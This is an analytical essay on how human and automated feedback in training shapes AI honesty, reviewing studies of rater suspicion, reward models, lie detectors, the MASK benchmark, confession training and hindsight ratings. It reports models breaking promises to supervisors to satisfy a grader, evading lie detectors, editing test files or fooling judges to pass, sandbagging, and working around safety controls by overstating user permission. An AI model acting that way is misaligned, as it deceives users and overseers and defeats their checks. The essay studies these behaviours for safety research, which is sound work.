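To find out whether raters penalize a suspected lie more than a mistake, researchers would have to keep the false answer the same and change only the explanation that raters believe. For example, raters could choose between "I ran the test and it passed" and "I don't know whether the code works." Researchers would tell all of them that no test had run. They would also tell one group that a faulty script had returned "passed", and the other that the model had detected that no test had run.

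The Bradley-Terry formula would convert the two groups' choices into differences in score. If the first group picked the false answer 27% of the time, the honest error would score 1 point below the admission of ignorance. If the second group picked it 2% of the time, the lie would score about 4 points below. The attribution of lying would account for the difference of about 3 points.

The closest experiment to this one is in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), where participants rated a system that looks for people in images. Its average rating was 95.0 when it missed nobody, 66.2 when its misses were plausible and 53.0 when they were implausible. Participants were therefore reacting to the kind of error as well as to whether one occurred. But an implausible miss makes a system look incompetent, which is different from looking dishonest.

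In the experiment on apologies by Ashktorab and colleagues, 40% of participants described the biased career advice as a minor error in their written comments, compared with 18% for the wrong reservation time. Yet the bias reduced trust in the chatbot more. Something besides the apparent size of the error may therefore have affected trust, perhaps a judgment about the chatbot's principles, but the researchers did not ask about lying.

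An AI system's manner can also affect ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect, on a five-point scale, than a standard persona and two sycophantic ones. This makes it more plausible that an impression of dishonesty would lower ratings too. The accountant experiment is more specific evidence, because the applicant's hiring rating fell further after an accusation of intent than after one of ignorance. But the students in that study were judging a person as a future employee. A rater who compares two answers and moves on has less reason to care about the chatbot's character.

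### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

If suspicion does change raters' choices, a reward model should learn the change. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. The rater sees an observation o, such as a chat or a log, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that could have produced it. The rater then chooses as if the observation were worth

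G_obs = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is how much the rater would value s if it were fully visible. Standard training treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns G_obs in place of G. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this. Even with unlimited data, training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In the case of the programmer's chatbot, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a true report of a passed test is worth 2 to the rater, a false one is worth −3, and "I have not tested it" is worth 0.5. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is false values it at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. True and false reports look the same, so both score 1, which is more than the honest admission scores. If the rater's suspicion rises to 40%, both score 0, which is less than the admission. The added suspicion deters the false report, but it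 equally penalises a chatbot that really ran the test.

Lang and colleagues give two examples of an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages, and training favours doing so unless the rater strongly suspects that a clean log hides a failed installation. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater strongly suspects that the agent skipped the installation, training favours long, detailed logs, although the rater would prefer not to read them.

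Lang and colleagues identify two faults that training on human feedback can produce. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its work look better than it is, and in *overjustification*, it sacrifices too much to make a good impression. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any suboptimal behaviour that training selects must show at least one of these faults. In their simulations, the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

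The theory idealises raters by assuming that they weigh their beliefs consistently. Reward models may distort raters' impressions further. The one that Zhou and colleagues tested turned a slight dislike of hedging into a severe penalty.

### Whether training changes honesty or only its appearance

Wen et al. and *Machine Bullshit* both found that feedback training can make answers more misleading, but neither separated the effect of suspected lying from the effect of errors that raters missed.

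Another experiment shows how closely a model's honesty can come to depend on its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

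Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version planned to make a promise and then break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or leadership in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks.

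The 9% shows that a model that cares about its grader can behave honestly when it thinks honesty earns the reward. But it might stop being honest wherever it thinks the grader wouldn't notice or mind. If raters punished only falsehoods that looked like lies, the model would have a reason to avoid those but not others. This last point is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues studied automatic graders in coding tasks, not people who suspected a lie. Their evidence also comes from a single training run.

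### A threshold for answering

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the premises would work together if they were all true. A chatbot can answer a question or abstain by saying it doesn't know. Its answer is right with probability p. Raters notice an error with probability d, and they read a noticed error as a lie with probability q.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
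| Error that raters don't notice | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Noticed error, read as honest | −e |
| Noticed error, read as a lie | −L |

The average cost of a noticed error is C = (1 − q)e + qL. The expected score for answering is therefore

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dC = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + C).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + C)).

With e = 1 and L = 4, the costs from the imagined test above, the chatbot should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds these thresholds:

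| Errors that raters notice | None read as lies (q = 0) | Half read as lies (q = 0.5) | All read as lies (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (d = 0.9) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 60% (d = 0.6) | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 30% (d = 0.3) | Below zero | 0.05 | 0.33 |

A threshold below zero means that answering pays even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Suspicion raises the threshold in every row, but caution remains greatest where errors are easy to notice. A chatbot trained on these scores would hesitate over the number of e's in "seventeen", which anyone can count, and answer freely about an obscure book that few raters would look up. Users need it to be more cautious about the book than the count, because they can catch a miscount themselves.

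A better score also doesn't require better answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, raters notice 90% of its errors, and they read half of those as lies. Three quite different changes would make answering worthwhile:

| Change | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| None | −0.26 |
| The chatbot is right 70% of the time | 0.06 |
| Raters notice only 70% of its errors | 0.02 |
| Raters read only 20% of noticed errors as lies | 0.06 |

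The chatbot has to know more or check more to be right more often. It can make errors harder to notice by writing more plausibly, as the models that Wen and colleagues studied did. It might reduce suspicion by sounding modest or offering an innocent excuse. Training would reward whichever of these changes appeared first.

The formula does not include the model's belief, so a lie and an honest error that are equally likely to be noticed and to arouse suspicion earn the same reward. A better disguised lie earns more. A false answer scores 1 − d(1 + C) on average, so a lie that raters notice 30% of the time and suspect in 10% of those cases scores 0.31, while an honest error that they notice 90% of the time and suspect in half of those cases scores −2.15.

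The scores still give a chatbot no reason to lie when it knows the right answer, because telling the truth earns the full 1 point. An incentive to lie arises when raters dislike the truth, as with "I have not tested it." Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this situation in a training experiment. Their simulated raters gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. A lie counted as detected if it was flagged by a detector that reads the model's internal activity. In one of about 65,000 examples, a finance chief asks an app's chatbot about any recent incidents, and the chatbot can disclose the one in its records or deny it.

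If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, so lying should score better than honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. In the experiment, however, models trained by trying out their own answers gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. They had learned which answers got past it. In the terms of the threshold model, training itself can lower d.

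Models did become honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when training strongly penalised them for moving away from their starting point. Another method, which learns from a fixed set of answers and leaves less room to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training against apparent lies can therefore produce real honesty, but the result depends on how many lies the detector catches and how freely the model can search for ways around it. The models were small and a formula stood in for human raters, so the experiment did not test whether people penalise apparent lies.

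The threshold model also leaves out suspicion of true answers and assumes that raters are neutral about abstention. But Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings more than any other fault. If abstention scores −0.5 instead of 0, the thresholds at d = 0.9 fall from 0.44 to 0.17 without suspicion of lying and from 0.78 to 0.67 with it.

### Suspicion as a useful sanction

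One could argue that communities of speakers need the extra penalty, because people who lose credibility when they lie have a reason to be truthful. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker can make assertions only if it produces statements whose function is to describe the world and the people it deals with can sanction it.

Williams and Bayne explain that feedback training may already meet part of this second requirement, so a lower reward for apparent lies could be the closest thing to a sanction that a chatbot can receive. The lower reward might also help, because in the threshold model it stops a chatbot that is only 60% sure from guessing where errors are easy to notice.

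Butlin and Viebahn do not draw this conclusion themselves. They think a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have anything to lose. But the defence requires only that the penalty make chatbots more honest, whether or not they have interests.

A chatbot can't avoid the penalty by being honest, because a penalty based on appearances also falls on honest errors. It also misses lies that look innocent. A person who fears a reputation for lying can at least stop lying, and will usually know whether they have stopped. Correction can supply most of the useful pressure without anyone having to guess at motives. The thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints would work just as well if its button meant "wrong" instead of "liar". Williams and Bayne describe a carer who tells a child, "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", which corrects the error without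 accusing anyone.

This reply doesn't cover one kind of suspicion. In the example by Lang and colleagues, a rater who distrusts a clean log removes the reward for hiding errors. The rater suspects a specific trick because of a specific sign, and the agent can respond by leaving its error messages visible. A general feeling that a chatbot seems shifty is much less useful for training.

### Strict liability for falsehood

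A tougher defence is that motives shouldn't matter. Strict liability, which is legal responsibility regardless of intent or fault, would count a chatbot's false statement against the system or its owner whatever the cause. Evans and colleagues come close to this position, although their standard covers only negligent falsehoods. They argue that AI systems can meet higher standards than people and that monitoring them costs less. They also suggest that society has less reason to protect an AI system's right to lie and may find harsh penalties for AI lies more acceptable.

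A recent German ruling supports the same point. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 a higher regional court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic because its website's chatbot had called the clinic's two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote. Eckert announces the ruling with the words "When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable", but the order he describes concerned false statements. English law may have more difficulty with such cases because its traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, as Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead*.

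Strict liability is a good argument for penalising falsehoods, but not for penalising them more when they look like lies. In the threshold model, strict liability would make L equal to e, so q would no longer matter. A developer who wanted a cautious chatbot could set the penalty for every noticed error at 4. At d = 0.9, the threshold would then be 0.78 whatever raters suspected, and the chatbot would gain nothing by making its errors look honest.

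It would still gain by making errors harder to notice. At d = 0.3, the same penalty gives a threshold of only 0.33, so strict liability works well only with thorough checking. Who is held liable also matters. A court order gives the clinic a reason to find out why its chatbot was wrong and to fix or remove it, whereas a low reward changes the chatbot's output without anyone having to find the cause.

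### Whether random suspicion averages out

Raters might also suspect lies so haphazardly that their suspicions have no lasting effect. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier theoretical result that gives this objection some support. It applies to raters who see everything and whose choices are random in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. With enough comparisons, we can infer from their choices how much they value each outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect training, so this kind of randomness does no harm.

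But suspicion can only lower a score, so its effects don't cancel out. If raters read half of all noticed errors as lies, purely by chance, the threshold at d = 0.9 still rises from 0.44 to 0.68. Averaging does soften extreme reactions, because a reward model fits the share of raters who choose each answer. If 90% of raters notice an error and all those who do read it as a lie, then with the scores used here, the answer would win about 9% of its comparisons with an abstention. The reward model would score this as −2.3, compared with −3.5 from the simple average in the threshold model.

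The objection is right that if suspicion were random, no change of wording could reduce it, so training would have no reason to make the chatbot sound more innocent. But the available evidence suggests that it isn't random. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues found assistants more deceptive when they had been wrong, and participants in the irony study gave different explanations for humans and machines. More data helps the reward model learn patterns like these.

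### Whether automatic checks make ratings less important

Developers now train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The program doesn't attribute a wrong answer to any cause. For these tasks, q is zero in the threshold model, and d is the share of errors that the tests catch. Folk attributions should matter less as automatic checks replace ratings, and the objection succeeds for tasks that can be checked this way.

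Automatic scoring doesn't protect honesty either, because the score also leaves out what the model believes. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, for example, later versions of the model became more willing to break a promise when they believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. On one measure of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the first model's behaviour by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 after it. For the second model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect varies widely.

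Many requests also have no automatic test. A program can check whether code runs, but can't easily check whether career advice is sound or a summary is fair. Developers can have people or AI judges rate such answers. AI judges learned from human writing, which is full of accusations of lying, and they might have picked up the same habits as people. No published study appears to have tested whether AI judges penalise an apparent lie more than an equally serious honest error.

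## Training and measuring honesty without relying on impressions

Raters usually have to judge a chatbot's honesty from the wording of its answers. Researchers have tried to use firmer evidence instead: the model's own answer to a neutral question, an answer key, a separate report on its work, or the outcome for someone who took its advice. Each method reduces the influence of a confident or evasive tone, but none directly shows what the model was trying to do.

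### Comparing a statement with a belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They argue that many existing honesty tests only measured how many facts a model knew, so a better-informed model looked more honest.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which the researchers keep 500 private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

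1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which describes a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose.
2. The researchers ask it about the same claim three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions to see whether the answers fit together.
3. A second language model reduces each reply to a plain value, such as "above 5%" or "no clear answer", and a program compares the values.

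If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Honesty compares the statement under pressure with this belief, and accuracy compares the belief with the facts:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

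In the last row, the model makes a true statement that it believes to be false, like the prisoner in Sartre's story.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. They list lie rates for ten, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are now old, and the rates don't measure how often models lie in everyday use. According to Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build MASK, people wrote the prompts adversarially against models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

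Newer results show no steady improvement in honesty. *Honesty and Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card (a company's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

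*The MASK Benchmark* scores honesty as the share of answers that aren't lies, so a model can score well by being evasive. A model that lies in 20% of examples, answers honestly in 20% and evades the other 60% gets an honesty score of 80%. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper favoured leaving out evasive answers, which would give this model 50%.

The scoring also affects one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, and the scoring can count a model as lying only when it has a consistent answer to contradict. Part of the apparent decline in honesty may therefore come from larger models having more such answers.

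To check their results, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered, they also asked it a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the automatic verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This agreement supports the claim that MASK detects statements that contradict a model's other answers. It is weaker evidence of intent to deceive, because a model that was role-playing could also say afterwards that its statements were false.

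### Lying, playing a part or following a habit

In one MASK example, a model has to play a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and knows about a security incident. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described itself snapping to attention with a face like a mask. MASK would count this as dishonest, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that the model was writing fiction, much as an actor speaks false lines without intending to deceive the audience.

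The Google DeepMind researchers asked several Google models whether such instructions were likely to appear in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than instructions from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. This doesn't prove that a model treats a prompt as fiction while answering it, since the question itself may raise the suspicion.

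A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop that identity, but it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop roleplaying. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, even though it contradicted Gemini's normal answer. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence.

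Even a misleading statement may come from habit. The researchers give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A similar experiment could help with the programmer's chatbot. If the chatbot claims it ran the test when the programmer can't see the command record, but not when the programmer can, its answer probably depends on what the programmer will believe.

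The paper considers several ways around these difficulties. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes contains an explicit plan to deceive, but a model may deceive without writing one down. Agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their claims, though real tasks also leave more room for innocent explanations.

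Another problem with staged tests is that models may recognise them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. A MASK score is therefore better for comparing how models respond to the same pressure than for deciding whether a particular statement was a lie.

### Making a wrong guess cost more than abstaining

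Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. We needn't suppose the model was lying, because no pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

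They argue that such guesses survive later training because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

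p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, but that doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. One that is 80% sure should answer, for an average of 0.2.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 40% chance on the rest:

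| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Usual score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Answers only when 90% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

Unlike the usual score, which rewards the model that guesses, the new score rewards the one that admits ignorance. The new scoring rule is equivalent to the earlier threshold model when raters notice every error and add no penalty for suspected lies.

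Stating the threshold also lets researchers check calibration by asking the same question at several thresholds and seeing whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to established benchmarks, because a few special hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

Scoring answers against a key removes the advantage of sounding certain and the effect of a rater's beliefs about the chatbot's motives. But a reliable key is hard to provide for career advice or a long summary, and some benchmarks use language models as graders, which may accept a bluff. The score can discourage both lies and honest errors, but it can't distinguish them. The argument for this scoring rests on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that trained a model with it.

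In Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its "net accuracy" was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the name suggests, it corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

### Rewarding an admission separately

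A rater may mark down a response for admitting "I did not actually run the test", so training may teach a chatbot to leave out the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission without changing the reward for the answer.

After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score is used to train only the report, so what the model admits doesn't affect the reward for its answer.

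The programmer's chatbot could therefore earn a high reward for falsely claiming that the test passed, then another for admitting that it ran no test. The second reward gives it a reason to confess but no new reason to be honest in the first place. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

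One experiment trained a model to write a letter in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternated, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why honesty might be the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking it has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model could instead admit the trick and point to the fake code as evidence. If the judge accepts that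 evidence more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it.

The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule, so the method can be used on many tasks. For the same reason, the reward still depends on the judge's impression of the confession, and a convincing false confession could also be rewarded. When the model had done nothing wrong, however, it usually reported good behaviour or did not mention any bad behaviour, both before and after training.

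Almost all the failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A chatbot misled by a faulty testing script would likewise have nothing to confess. But a confession doesn't prove that the answer was a lie, because the model may find an error only when it rechecks its work. In the letter example, it seems to have recounted the words before admitting that the first sentence was the wrong length.

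The 2026 follow-up used an improved version of the training. When the model misbehaved, it became more likely to say so and to admit that it had therefore failed an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model was told that any model scoring above 50% would not go into use. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit, the motive that would distinguish sandbagging from error.

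Barak and colleagues compared how well an automatic monitor did with a model's confessions and with its written reasoning. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions, although some tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions may also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about.

Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary answers, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't improve or harm that answer.

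### Asking for a rating after the outcome is known

A customer may be delighted with a chatbot's advice until the television arrives without the promised 8K screen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether training works better when the rating comes after such a discovery. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the discovery so that no one has to buy a television:

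1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the chosen product has the required feature.
3. The simulated customer compares two such interactions, taking the outcomes into account.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these preferences.

A chatbot that is rated immediately can gain reward by raising the customer's hopes. Exaggeration doesn't help when the rating is made in hindsight, because the product's features don't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors are independent of the chatbot's answers.

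The training preferences came from a language model, but 200 people then tried the trained chatbots. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
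| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People initially liked both chatbots about equally, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference. The researchers also reported that the model trained with hindsight hallucinated less in further tests on questions outside shopping. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Hindsight reduces the advantage of a falsehood that nobody notices at first, but only if the outcome exposes it. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no television met their needs could have kept its good rating. The outcome also doesn't show why a statement was false. A customer who receives the wrong television may suspect a lie even if the shop gave the chatbot a faulty product list.

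### Raters who can check, and separate questions

Raters can sometimes check a chatbot's claim without waiting for an outcome. The programmer's chatbot left a command record, and a rater who reads it can see that no test ran. But raters may not use the evidence available to them. Anthropic's early raters, for example, preferred answers with dead links. Developers could therefore make checking part of the task and allow time for it.

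A confession could also help raters. Barak and colleagues point out that a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than find every fault in an answer. This should also be true for people, though the published confession results concern AI judges.

Developers could also ask raters about accuracy, confidence and intent separately:

| Question | Evidence the rater needs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
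| Is the statement true? | Sources or the command record | Reward |
| Does the answer's confidence fit the evidence? | The same evidence and the answer's wording | Reward |
| If it is false, what is the likeliest reason? | Evidence about the model's beliefs and aims, with "can't tell" as an option | Investigation |

Suppose two raters discover that no test ran. One suspects a lie, the other a faulty script. If they each give one overall score from 1 to 5, they might choose 1 and 3. With separate questions, both can mark the statement as false and too confident, and they disagree only in the third answer. If the developer leaves that answer out of the reward, the suspicion does no direct harm, but it can still prompt someone to look for the cause.

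Parts of this approach are already in use. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored correctness separately from overall helpfulness, and the AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored truthfulness and honesty separately. Neither the raters nor the judge was asked whether a false statement was a lie, carelessness or a malfunction.

Raters may not answer separate questions fully independently, since a bad impression of an answer also lowered the factual ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected. Developers could reduce this risk by asking about intent last, or by having different people answer that question.

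### How companies define and count dishonesty

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "honesty" for different things. According to *Honesty and Hallucinations*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview divides honesty into truthfulness, calibration and non-deception. Truthfulness means asserting only what the model believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. Non-deception also rules out creating a false impression through framing, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness.

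In OpenAI's work on confessions, honesty applies to the report a model gives after its answer. A model can get full marks for honesty by admitting that it has just misled the user. Under Anthropic's definition, the original answer would still be dishonest. OpenAI's usage is specific to one training method and is not its complete policy, but anyone comparing the two companies' honesty scores would be comparing different things.

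Anthropic's September card covers related behaviour in separate sections on misleading users, factual hallucinations, MASK, and lying during training. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. A single honesty score could hide either change.

Some published figures combine deception with other problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports an overall measure of misaligned behaviour that includes both deception and cooperation with users' misuse. That measure could improve if the model refused more harmful requests while still deceiving people just as often.

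A narrower count is easier to interpret. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the models, cites Anthropic's card as reporting a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This measure is close to the programmer's problem because a reader can check a summary against the work. But calling a summary "dishonest" implies more than that it doesn't match the work, since a careless summary can also be wrong.

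OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination benchmark, but Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who object that the card gives barely any details of it, not even the number of test items. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how precise the result is. The card discusses alignment tests separately, and an update six days after publication added that observing no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

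Experts with access to a model also have to infer its intent. Anthropic's September card reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A record of the model's actions doesn't directly show its aim or what it believed it was permitted to do. Researchers could gather more evidence by rerunning the scenario with different information, such as an explicit statement that the user had not given permission, or by separately asking the model what the user had allowed.

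If the model still overstated its permission but acknowledged, when asked separately, that it had none, a simple misunderstanding would be less likely. That wouldn't be conclusive, because the model's separate answer may not match what it represented during the task. Anthropic has much better evidence for its verdict than a user who suspects a lie after one false answer, but the verdict is still an inference.

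Researchers also often describe models as people. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* used a program to search the abstracts of papers about language models for sentences that treat a technology like a person, and found at least one in 48% of them by December 2024. The paper suggests that researchers could describe a model's output without assigning it an intention. An incident report on the programmer's chatbot, for example, could state that the model said a test had passed and that the record contains no passed test, then separately list any evidence about the model's belief and purpose.
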